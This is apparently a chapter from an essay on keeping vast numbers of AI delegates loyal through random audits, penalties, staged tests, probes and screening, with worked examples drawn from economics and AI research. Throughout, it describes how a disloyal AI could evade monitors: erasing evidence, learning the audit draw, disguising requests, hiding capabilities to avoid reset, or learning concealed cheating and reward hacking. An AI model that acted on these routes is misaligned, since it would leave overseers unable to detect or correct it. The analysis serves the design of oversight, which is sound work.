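The threat of an audit can change the behaviour of delegates that are never inspected. Drivers slow down on roads where the police sometimes set speed traps, although few of them ever meet one. If delegates respond to risk in the same way, the centre needs far fewer inspections to deter betrayal than to detect it. Giving every delegate a 1 percent chance of inspection might be enough to deter a lone traitor among ten billion, whereas the centre would have to inspect 99 percent of them to find that traitor with 99 percent confidence.

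### How large does the risk have to be?

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated a criminal as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. Suppose a betrayal is worth g to a delegate if it succeeds and costs the delegate F if the centre finds out. The centre audits the betrayal with probability p, and the audit exposes it with probability d, the detection rate. On average, betrayal then earns the delegate

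(1 − p·d)·g − p·d·F

If loyal service earns it zero, betrayal doesn't pay when

p·d ≥ g / (g + F)

If the penalty is 99 times the gain, a 1 percent chance of exposure is enough to keep a delegate loyal. The chance has to be 50 percent if the penalty equals the gain, and 99 percent if the gain is 99 times the penalty.

The table applies this to the regime. It assumes that a betrayal takes one day, an inspection covers one day's work, and the detection rate is 90 percent. A light inspection uses one delegate-day of computation, and a close reading at the rate of METR's investigation uses about 15.

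| Penalty compared with gain | Delegates to inspect each day | Inspection share, light inspections | Inspection share, close readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Equal to the gain | 56% | 56% | 830% |
| A 99th of the gain | Impossible | – | – |

The light inspections would probably find less than 90 percent of betrayals, so they would cost more than the table shows. Larger penalties can reduce the computation needed. With a penalty about 1,700 times the gain, the centre could lower the inspection share for close readings to 1 percent. Slow betrayals also need fewer inspections to deter, because a delegate that needs ten days risks inspection ten times. With a penalty of 99 times the gain, close readings would deter a ten-day betrayal at an inspection share of only 1.7 percent.

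*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a scheme for exposing false reports in supply chains, derives the same condition and notes that it assumes a single decision by a party that is indifferent to risk. A party that dislikes risk, or expects to face the same choice again, is easier to deter. The formula also assumes that a delegate loses the gain when caught. That is reasonable for a stolen password, which the centre can change, but not for an assassination. If the delegate keeps the gain either way, the condition becomes p·d ≥ g/F, and a penalty equal to the gain deters only if exposure is certain.

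Human conspirators usually have to share the proceeds. In the supply-chain model, splitting one gain among k parties reduces the penalty needed to deter each of them, unless they also cover for each other and so lower the chance of detection. Copies of one delegate may not have to split anything, because if ten million of them want the same rival to take power, each gets everything it wants when the rival succeeds.

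Someone also has to carry out the threat. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that when regulators use AI to monitor firms, a partial investment can produce congestion rather than deterrence. The problem is worst when people have to review every flagged case and there aren't enough reviewers. The regime would face the same difficulty with its 22 million false alarms. If the centre punished suspects without reviewing them, loyal delegates would share the risk of punishment, and the threat would lose force because delegates are deterred by the extra risk that betrayal brings.

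### Why the audits have to be unpredictable

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. If the centre inspected everything, no delegate would betray it and the inspections would be wasted. But if it then stopped inspecting, delegates would again gain by betraying it. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random.

The centre inspects just often enough to make a disloyal delegate indifferent, which is Becker's condition again. The delegate betrays just often enough that an inspection barely repays its cost. If an inspection costs c and exposing a betrayal saves the centre L, that happens when the delegate betrays with probability

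c / (d·L)

Suppose a close reading takes 15 delegate-days and exposing a betrayal saves 150,000. At a detection rate of 90 percent, a disloyal delegate would betray the centre on one day in 9,000. The penalty doesn't enter this calculation, so doubling it wouldn't change how often delegates betray the centre. It would let the centre inspect less.

The centre can escape this result by committing in advance to an inspection rate slightly above Becker's threshold, telling the delegates the rate, and keeping to it even when inspectors find nothing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses audits with this kind of commitment, where a principal verifies the claims of people who might lie to obtain benefits or credit. Governments find such a commitment hard to keep, because after ten years in which inspectors find nothing, cutting inspections looks like an obvious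 way to save money. A regime of AI delegates could write the inspection rate into software, but whoever controls the software could still change the rate.

Audits on a fixed timetable would not keep delegates loyal, even at a high inspection rate. Becker's condition has to hold on every day when a delegate could act. If inspectors always come on Mondays, the chance of an audit on Tuesday is zero, so the condition fails that day.

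Delegates also mustn't control the random draw that selects records for audit. If an audit has a 10 percent chance of catching a cheat, the penalty has to be nine times the gain to deter cheating. But if the cheat can secretly run the draw up to five times and submit one that misses the bad record, the chance of detection falls to one in 100,000, and the penalty has to be 99,999 times the gain. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how an organisation can prove that it chose a sample of its own records fairly.

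### What happened when governments audited officials?

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested the effect of audits on corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village project ordinarily had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

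Olken then measured how much money had disappeared. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. The gap between the resulting cost estimate and the village's accounts averaged about 28 percent of spending without the extra audits and about 19 percent with them. So even when the chance of an audit was 100 percent, more than two-thirds as much money went missing as without the extra audits. A likely reason is that the chance of a penalty remained well below 100 percent. The audits also led projects to hire more of the officials' relatives, which suggests that some officials changed their methods.

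Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with others undergoing their first audit. The lottery had determined which municipalities were audited earlier, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike. Corruption was 8 percent lower in the previously audited municipalities. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

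That study measures what officials learn from going through an audit, whereas *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) measures how they respond to the threat of one. When the Brazilian government temporarily raised some municipalities' yearly audit risk by about 20 percentage points, the share of irregular purchases fell by roughly 15 percentage points. The paper found no effect on the quality of local health services.

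These experiments show that the threat of an audit can change behaviour, but we can infer little about AI delegates from their effect sizes. The officials were taking money from road budgets and purchases, and they could lose their careers, their reputations or their freedom. A delegate may care about none of these, and by betraying a regime it could gain control of it. A remaining theft rate of 19 percent is also tolerable in road building, but a similar rate of treason would not be.

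Human officials differ in how tempted they are and how much they fear disgrace, so raising the risk of an audit persuades a few more of them to behave. Ten million copies of an AI in the same situation would all have the same threshold, the lowest inspection rate that keeps them loyal. If it were 1 percent, cutting inspections from slightly above that rate to slightly below it would make all of them disloyal at once. The centre could not find the threshold by gradually cutting inspections and watching for a small rise in misconduct, because the first sign might be a general revolt.

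### What would a delegate lose?

The easiest penalty for the centre to impose is to reset or delete a disloyal delegate. Unlike most humans, however, a delegate may not care whether it survives. In that case its loss from the penalty, F, is zero, and betrayal is worthwhile at any chance of exposure below 100 percent.

Deletion might still deprive the delegate of something else it wants. A delegate that secretly works for a foreign power, for example, could no longer help that power from its post. But if copies of it hold other posts, they can continue the work, and deleting one delegate does little to stop it.

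The centre could threaten to withdraw all ten million copies of a version if one were proven to have betrayed it. Withdrawal would seriously set back any goal the copies shared. The centre would probably want to withdraw them anyway, since the others are likely to have the same fault. But the regime would also lose a thousandth of its workforce until it could install a replacement, and it would have to be very sure that the first alarm was real.

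Even a large penalty may be small compared with the prize. With a detection rate of 90 percent, inspecting every delegate's work would deter only those whose gain from betrayal was at most nine times their penalty. A delegate that could seize permanent control of the regime might value that at thousands of times its present post. Deterrence would then depend on making a successful coup unlikely, because g is the delegate's expected gain after accounting for every way the attempt might fail other than an audit. If only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, g is one ten-thousandth of the prize.

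The centre also has to choose penalties without knowing what a disloyal delegate wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses how to give incentives to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. Its theory relies on the fact that an agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. The centre can't rely on this for loyalty, because a disloyal delegate can easily imitate a loyal one.

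Harsh penalties may also make loyal delegates secretive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers an AI that expects humans to halt it if they discover how capable it is. If the AI expects to gain more by continuing to run than it loses by hiding its abilities, it hides them whether or not it is aligned with the humans, so concealment is not evidence of disloyalty. Similarly, a loyal delegate that wants to keep serving the centre has a reason to hide anything that might trigger a reset.

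A delegate that stays loyal only because it fears audits still has its old aims. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds, in an evolutionary model, that alignment established by human control can gradually erode once the control ends. Deliberate traitors could turn much faster. In a succession crisis, when nobody knows who will order the next audit, every delegate that audits had deterred could become dangerous on the same day.

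### When delegates can hide the evidence

Becker's formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but a delegate can lower it by concealing its actions. Gans and Holden model an AI agent that chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into concealment, such as rewriting its command history or carrying out a step in a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The provider, who corresponds to the centre here, commits to a lottery over evaluators and sets the size of the penalties.

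With human offenders, the size of a fine is limited by what they own, and employees want compensation for working under the risk of a severe penalty. Neither limit applies to an AI whose training objective the provider writes. Gans and Holden therefore find that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that:

1. The evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
2. The agent cannot learn the result of the audit lottery before it acts.
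3. The provider can raise the penalty above the mere loss of the reward for the task.

A small example shows why the evidence matters. Suppose a betrayal is worth 10 to a delegate and the penalty is 100. If the delegate acts openly, an audit finds the betrayal 90 percent of the time. The delegate can spend 4 to hide part of the evidence, which cuts detection to 30 percent, or 8 to erase all of it, which cuts detection to zero. For simplicity, the delegate keeps the gain even if the centre catches it. The table shows what the delegate can expect to earn.

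| Chance of an audit | Open betrayal | Partly hidden | Evidence erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 21% | −8.9 | −0.3 | 2 |

First suppose that the delegate can't erase the evidence. At an audit rate of 6 percent, it betrays the centre openly and is caught 5.4 percent of the time. At 10 percent, it hides part of the evidence and is caught only 3 percent of the time. At 21 percent, it stays loyal because betrayal no longer pays. Gans and Holden likewise find that stronger auditing can lower the catch rate among agents that continue to violate the rules, and that the harm these agents do to third parties can rise. A centre that saw its catch rate fall as it raised the audit rate from 6 to 10 percent might conclude that audits don't work and give up before reaching a rate that would keep the delegate loyal.

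For each way of betraying the centre, the audit rate that deters it is

p = net gain / (detection rate × penalty)

where the net gain is what remains after the cost of concealment. The centre has to meet the highest of these thresholds. In the example, the highest is 20 percent, for the partly hidden betrayal. If the centre raised the penalty to 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2 percent, which is how severe penalties make rare audits sufficient.

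If the delegate can erase the evidence, the detection rate in the formula is zero and the threshold is infinite. The delegate nets 2 from betrayal no matter how often the centre audits it or how severe the penalty is. To deter it, the centre would have to raise the cost of erasing the evidence above 10 or reduce the gain from betrayal below 8. A record that delegates can't alter is therefore worth more to the centre than a heavier punishment.

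Rare audits with severe penalties are also the most vulnerable to a delegate that finds out which cases the centre will audit. Suppose finding out reduces the delegate's payoff by 2. It then betrays the centre only when no audit is coming, which earns it 10 × (1 − p) − 2 on average, where p is the audit rate. This is positive whenever the audit rate is below 80 percent. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the delegate never betrays the centre in an audited case. At an audit rate of 0.2 percent, it could betray the centre safely in 99.8 percent of cases.

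The centre can hold the audit lottery after the delegate has acted, so that the delegate can't learn the result in advance. This works if the centre can still undo the damage. To prevent an irreversible act, the centre would have to make the delegate submit its plan and then wait for the draw, which could be impractical in a fast-moving crisis.

Gans and Holden conclude that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the evidence mostly survived, but the penalty was too small and the method of grading was fixed in advance. They also analyse tasks that an agent cannot complete by authorised means. If stopping earns nothing and the only penalty for cheating is losing the reward, an attempt to cheat that takes no effort cannot leave the agent worse off. The provider can correct this by giving credit for stopping. Similarly, an agent that has already broken the rules may have nothing more to lose.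 A further penalty for continuing can restore the incentive to stop, provided that it is hard enough to continue without leaving evidence.

All this assumes that the penalty affects the agent's choices. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its options.

### When the penalty is part of training

Developers usually make a penalty affect an AI's choices by applying it during training. They run the model on many tasks, lower its score whenever a monitor detects misconduct, and adjust its weights to favour behaviour that scored well. This process doesn't require the model to anticipate punishment. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares AI misconduct with theories from criminology, finds no evidence in the incidents it examines that AI systems anticipate sanctions in the classical sense. A closer match is restrictive deterrence, where offenders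 respond to punishment by changing how they offend.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, explains this as a form of natural selection. A penalty acts only on cheating the monitor detects, so it can favour a model that cheats out of sight as well as one that works honestly. The outcome depends on the task. In Hochberg's mathematical model, a penalty can restore honest effort on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On tasks where it isn't confident, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if hiding is less burdensome than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating is more rewarding than honest work. If a task is impossible and cheating and hiding both take little effort, only near-certain detection removes the incentive to conceal.

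The threat of an audit would work best in routine jobs, where delegates have the least reason to cheat. An envoy told to secure a treaty it cannot get would face much more pressure to deceive the centre about its progress.

Experiments with AI models support this worry. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents against a fixed monitor. Deception first declined, then rose sharply as the agents found more elaborate ways to mislead the monitor. When the researchers kept updating the monitor, deception fell to a low level, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. Baum (2026) is less optimistic in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, arguing that better monitors help but lead to a contest between monitor and agent in which humans may be unable to tolerate even one loss.

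A low rate of misconduct in training is also hard to interpret. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) cites a case in which training against scheming reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The paper argues that developers can't tell from training records whether a model always obeys or obeys only where somebody would notice a violation. The two kinds of model behave identically in every case the developer checks. The paper also describes a model that learned to exploit faulty grading during training. Before that training, the model answered 0.7 percent of the harmful requests it was supposed to refuse, and afterwards it answered 29 percent of them when it could see that a grader would reward an answer.

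Larger penalties are not a safe solution either. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties favour genuine compliance only within a certain range. Delegates still do better by serving themselves when penalties are below that range, and evading control or only appearing aligned becomes more attractive than complying when penalties are above it.

Hochberg identifies two measures that don't always favour concealment: withdrawing the reward for cheating, and rewarding an honest report that a task can't be done. The second is similar to Gans and Holden's credit for stopping. Its drawback is that a delegate rewarded for giving up may give up too soon.

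The centre can also keep some monitors out of training. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor starts to detect much less cheating but the independent one doesn't, the model has probably learned to hide its cheating. A second set of probes would add almost nothing to the regime's costs.

However, training can change a model's activations as well as its behaviour, and a probe that reads the new activations may give a falsely low score. Hochberg examined 266 published training runs and found that this error was partly avoidable. Feeding the trained model's outputs to a frozen model, which training hadn't changed, revealed some problems that the ordinary probes had missed. Other problems appeared only in checks of behaviour.

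### Tests that look like real work

The centre may be able to control some delegates without penalties. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a principal who cannot punish an AI but can test it before use and erase its memory of each test. The AI knows how the scheme works but can't tell whether its current task is a test or real.

The principal gives the AI N tests and puts it to work only if it behaves well in all of them. A disloyal AI gets nothing if the principal never uses it, loses 1 if it does the real task loyally, and gains R if it betrays the principal in the real task. If it always betrays, it fails the first test. If it always behaves, it gets the job but serves the principal loyally, which it likes even less than having no job. Its best strategy is to behave well with probability

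N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

each time it faces the task. It can't save its betrayal for the real task, because it can't tell which one that is. The table shows the resulting chance that a disloyal AI passes every test.

| Number of tests | R = 1 | R = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 35% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 14% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 0.2% |

With enough tests, the principal can almost always identify a disloyal AI, but the more the AI wants to betray, the more tests this takes. This is the screening effect of the tests. The tests also have a disciplining effect, in that a disloyal AI that gets the job will sometimes behave well in it.

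Chen and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that a disloyal AI would rather have no job than serve loyally. If it preferred loyal service to no job, the principal could make it behave perfectly.

A delegate that suspects it is being tested is less of a problem in this model than in an ordinary test. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and is just as suspicious during its real work, it behaves well then too.

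The centre could apply the same idea to delegates already at work by giving them false opportunities to betray it. These would act like audits with a detection rate near 100 percent, because the testers would see everything the delegate did. Suppose a delegate gets one real chance a year to open an armoury to rebels, and the centre stages 99 false ones that look the same. Whenever the delegate takes a chance, it has a 99 percent risk of exposing itself. That is enough to deter it even if the gain is 99 times the penalty, the case in which ordinary audits with a detection rate of 90 percent were useless. If each false opportunity took an hour, the 99 would use about 1.1 percent of the delegate's year, plus the cost of staging them. This works because the dangerous moments are rare and short. If each lasted a year, the centre could not stage 99 false ones for every real one.

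The false opportunities have to be convincing, but they do not have to be perfect. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works if the AI receives clues about whether a task is real, as long as every clue it might see also appears in some tests. A disloyal delegate that waits for a clue no tester can produce would defeat the scheme. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of a very large number. The ruler's real death might be another such clue if delegates could confirm it from many independent sources.

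Delegates that remember their past are also harder to test. The principal can still keep them uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random between zero and N, with each number equally likely, and putting the AI to work once it passes that many tests. A disloyal AI's best response is to betray at the first opportunity, which is almost always a test.

But the principal then has to stick to the draw, even when the result is no tests. Chen and colleagues show that testing is worthless if the principal can't commit to this. The AI knows that the task after the greatest possible number of tests must be real, so it would certainly betray the principal there. The principal knows this too, so it would learn nothing from good behaviour up to that point. A clerk that the centre resets every night can't tell its thousandth test from its first day of real work, but an envoy remembers three years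 of negotiations, so the centre would have to let a lottery decide when to trust it.

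## How much does aiming audits at risk save?

A random audit is as likely to fall on a clerk that files tax forms as on a delegate that guards a weapons site. The centre could get more from the same computation by aiming its audits at delegates that look suspicious, or that could do great damage if they turned. For a single inspection, the benefit it can expect per unit of cost is

p·d·L / c

where p is the probability that the delegate is disloyal, d is the detection rate, L is the damage that exposing it would prevent, and c is what the inspection costs. The centre should start where this number is highest.

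The example in the table uses invented probabilities and damages, and assumes that inspections never miss a problem. The clerks and the guard get a close reading of one day's work, which costs about 15 delegate-days at METR's rate. The envoy gets a deep audit.

| Delegate | Probability of disloyalty | Damage, in delegate-years | Damage prevented per delegate-year of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
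| Ordinary clerk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| Clerk that a probe has flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 240 |
| Guard at a weapons site | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 24,000 |
| Envoy | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1 |

Inspecting the ordinary clerk costs four times what it saves. Inspecting the guard is far more worthwhile than inspecting the flagged clerk, even though nobody suspects the guard of anything. The envoy is more suspect and more dangerous than most delegates, but a deep audit is so expensive that it saves barely more than it costs.

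*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, similarly ranks checks by how much each strengthens verification per unit of cost, then randomises them so that agents can't predict the next one.

Choosing which delegates to audit by the harm they could do is safer than choosing by how suspicious they seem. A delegate can hide its motives, but the centre knows which delegates hold dangerous powers because it grants those powers itself. Suppose one delegate in 10,000, or a million in all, holds a post where a single betrayal could do irreparable harm. Reading everything those delegates do at METR's rate would mean an inspection share of 0.15 percent. A yearly deep audit of each would mean a share of 10 percent, or 1 percent if the centre could limit such posts to 100,000 delegates.

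The list of dangerous posts could still be incomplete, because some power is informal. It might omit a delegate that summarises the ruler's morning reports, or one that maintains a memory file that a million other delegates read.

### How far should the centre lean on suspicion?

When inspections repeat, inspecting delegates in proportion to how suspicious they look is no better than choosing them at random. William Press proved this for airport security in a paper whose abstract Schneier (2010) quotes in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*. Screeners who profile strongly waste effort on the same innocent people again and again. The best strategy is to screen people in proportion to the square root of their risk. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should get three times as many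 screenings.

The arithmetic carries over to the regime. Suppose there is one disloyal delegate, and p_i is the probability that it is delegate i. If the centre inspects delegate i with probability r_i each day, the average wait until it catches the traitor is

Σ p_i / (r_i·d)

In the earlier schedule, the centre inspected 1 percent of delegates a day with a detection rate of 90 percent, and the wait was 111 days. Suppose a risk score assigns half of the total probability to a suspicious 1 percent of the workforce, and the centre still makes 100 million inspections a day.

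| How the centre divides its inspections | Daily chance for the suspicious 1% | Daily chance for the rest | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 1% | 111 days |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 0.5% | 111 days |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 9.1% | 0.92% | 67 days |

Proportional inspection would catch a traitor in the suspicious group in about two days, but one outside it would go uncaught for an average of 220 days. The square-root rule cuts the overall wait by 40 percent at no extra cost. However, it needs accurate probabilities, which Scientific American says are hard to get even for air travellers. The result also assumes that inspections must be repeated. If loyalty never changed, the centre could check each delegate just once, starting with the most suspicious.

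### Screening everything and reading a little

To get risk scores, the centre needs a check cheap enough to run on all the delegates' work. A second and more expensive inspector then reads only what the first check flags. If the first stage costs c1 as a share of the work, passes on a fraction f of it, and the second stage would cost c2 if it read everything, the inspection share is

c1 + f·c2

The table assumes a probe that adds 0.1 percent to the cost. The second stage is either a model as large as the delegate, which costs as much to run as the work it reads, or a close reading that costs 15 times as much.

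| Share of work passed on | Equal-sized inspector | Close reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.25% |

When disloyalty is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so f is almost equal to the first stage's false-alarm rate. The centre can cut the bill as far as it likes by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more real cases.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a system on requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepted the probe's classification when the score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one configuration, it made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash about 8 percent of cases brought errors below those of either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Beyond a certain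 point, sending Flash more cases made the results worse.

They also chose their thresholds to suit a company with paying customers, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An audit regime meant to guard against a coup would presumably weight missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, and so pass on much more traffic for closer inspection.

In one version of Anthropic's two-stage filter against requests for help with weapons, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and it passed on roughly 10 percent of traffic. The system therefore cost 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77 percent of that, so a cheaper second stage would have saved little. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a probe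 and added another probe to the second. The new system cost an eighth as much as the previous version and a fortieth as much as a single classifier reading every exchange.

A newer model and better software, rather than targeting, account for part of that 40-fold saving, because they had already cut the cost of the second-stage classifier to a third. Screening and probes account for the remaining factor of about 13. An older generation of these filters added 23 percent to the cost of running the model, and the single classifier cost about 50 percent more than those filters. If those figures still apply, the new system adds a little under 1 percent.

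On real traffic, the filter flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for the older generation. If the regime could match that rate, closely reading the flagged work would add 0.75 percent to the inspection share. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the filter, and nobody found a single trick that extracted full answers to all eight test questions. But the filter looks for requests for weapons, which are much easier to recognise than disloyalty.

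### How many deep audits does a good screen save?

Aiming audits at risk matters most when failures are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff understand research that AI has done for them. If 25 percent of the work would fail, 17 random audits every three months have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 459 audits if only 1 percent would fail. The paper therefore recommends relying more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

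A screen helps by concentrating the disloyal delegates in a small group. If the screen flags 1 percent of the workforce and that group contains 43 percent of the disloyal delegates, a random member of the group is 43 times as likely to be disloyal as a random delegate. Those rates come from a probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested for detecting high-stakes conversations, so they are optimistic for disloyalty. The table shows how many deep audits the centre would need for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one disloyal delegate, assuming the audits never miss.

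| Disloyal delegates | Audits drawn from everyone | Inspection share | Audits drawn from the flagged 1% | Inspection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 46,000 | 0.46% | 1,100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 million | 46% | 107,000 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 450 million | 4,500% | 10 million | about 100% |
| 1 | 9.9 billion | 99,000% | Impossible | – |

The screen makes it affordable to detect a plot of 10,000 delegates, which random deep audits could not do. But the chance of catching a lone traitor cannot exceed 43 percent, even if the centre audits the whole flagged group, because the screen fails to flag the traitor 57 percent of the time.

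A saving of 43-fold is also much larger than the best field evidence suggests. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the rate of pollution inspections for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had chosen.

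Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose its targets. In simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This advantage was large given that, according to the study, the regulator had poor information about pollution. At that ratio, targeted inspections at a 1 percent rate would achieve as much as random ones at 3 percent.

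The regulator achieved this by concentrating its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. It might visit those ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit. This is sensible for pollution, because a little extra smoke from a mostly clean factory does limited harm. But if AI delegates were audited this way, a disloyal one would want to work in the half that auditors rarely check.

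### What happens to work that passes the screen?

In a purely targeted system, nobody looks again at work that the first stage has passed as safe. If a probe misses a disloyal delegate by chance, it may catch that delegate the next day. But if the delegate's thoughts don't resemble anything in the probe's training examples, the probe will keep missing it, and the delegate can stay in its post indefinitely. Random sampling is slow, but it can select any delegate for audit, including those the probe always passes.

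A delegate that has learned what the screen detects can also stay below the threshold on purpose. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite requests for cyberattacks as stories that made the attack seem a natural part of the plot. Their chosen probe missed 42 percent of these, compared with 9 percent of plain requests. Flash missed 21 percent, so the second stage would not have caught all the disguised requests even if it had reviewed every one. A disguise that worked for one delegate would probably work for all its copies.

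The remedy is a random floor, which means that every delegate keeps some minimum chance of inspection however harmless it looks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) puts this in a formula for auditing the verdicts of automated judges:

chance of audit = max(minimum, λ·σ), up to a limit of 1

Here σ is high for types of case whose outcome is hard to predict, and λ adjusts the total to the budget.

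Suppose the regime's floor is a close reading of 0.01 percent of delegates each day, or a million of them. The inspection share is 0.15 percent. At a detection rate of 90 percent, a lone traitor that the screen can't detect would survive for an average of 30 years, so the floor offers almost no protection against it. If 10,000 delegates evaded the screen in the same way, the floor would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one within about five days. If a whole version did, about a thousand of its copies would be inspected on the first day. All this assumes that a close reading can detect what the probe missed.

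### How random audits measure what targeting misses

The centre can also use the floor to estimate how much misconduct its screen misses. Suppose inspectors read a random sample of one million days of work and find 50 cases of misconduct, 40 of which the screen had flagged. The screen is missing about 20 percent, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. Across the regime, these rates would mean about 500,000 cases a day, of which about 100,000 go unflagged. Targeted audits can't reveal the miss rate because they cover only work that the screen flagged. Both counts would still omit any misconduct that the inspectors failed to recognise.

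The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, has long run both random and targeted audits. It examines about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, almost line by line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It uses the results to estimate unpaid tax ($441 billion in one recent estimate) and to train the model that picks returns for the targeted audits, which are narrower and aim to collect money.

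Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could both raise revenue and estimate total evasion. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted evasion raised plenty of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate. Adding even a small number of random choices greatly reduced the bias. To remove it completely, they gave riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection, then weighted each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1 in 100 chance counted as 100 returns. This makes the estimate noisier, and the method fails if any return has no chance of selection.

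If the centre only wants to measure disloyalty, it has little reason to target its audits. In simulations from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, uniform auditing gave estimates with a variance only 7.7 percent above the theoretical minimum. Targeting reduced this to 1.8 percent, but only with half a million episodes. The paper's statistical guarantees apply only to a single frozen agent, so they would not cover delegates that keep learning.

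### What if delegates know the audit rates?

A regime doesn't have to keep its audit rates secret if it sets them correctly. In the model by Das and colleagues, people claim to belong to categories, those in higher categories receive more, and an audit always exposes a false claim. For the regime, the categories could be levels of access to its computer systems, and a disloyal delegate might claim that its job requires more access than it does.

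Suppose three levels of access are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a delegate, and the penalties for falsely claiming them are 3, 4 and 5. A delegate entitled to the lowest level gets 1 by being honest. A false claim earns it the value of the higher level minus the audit rate times the penalty, so the rate that makes lying no better than honesty is

(value of the level claimed − 1) / penalty

This comes to 25 percent for the middle level and 40 percent for the highest. Rates slightly above these keep everyone honest, even if every delegate knows them. If the centre audited only claims to the highest level, liars would claim the middle one instead, so it has to audit claims to both levels often enough to remove the gain from lying. Nobody gains by falsely claiming the lowest level, so in this model the centre never audits it.

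Honesty looks cheap at these rates. If 90 percent of delegates are entitled to the lowest level, 9 percent to the middle and 1 percent to the highest, the centre audits only 2.65 percent of them. But suppose it has a fixed budget of that size and every delegate claims the highest level at once. The audits are then spread so thin that each liar faces a 2.65 percent chance of exposure, and lying earns 2.87. Das and colleagues prove that universal lying remains a stable outcome until the budget covers a certain share of all agents:

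(highest value − second-highest value) / highest penalty

In the example, that is 20 percent. Under the same budget, either complete honesty or complete dishonesty can therefore persist, depending on what the delegates expect of each other. Ten million copies of one delegate could presumably agree to lie more easily than ten million human applicants could.

The centre can avoid this by promising a rate rather than a number of audits. If it will audit 40 percent of claims to the highest level however many there are, agents can't lower their chance of being audited by lying en masse. The centre must be able to divert enough computation from ordinary work to keep that promise, though it should rarely have to. Das and colleagues find that when the principal pays for each audit and has no fixed budget, adjusting the rates after seeing the claims is no better than announcing them beforehand. This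 holds if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than the value of the claims, and if no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern.

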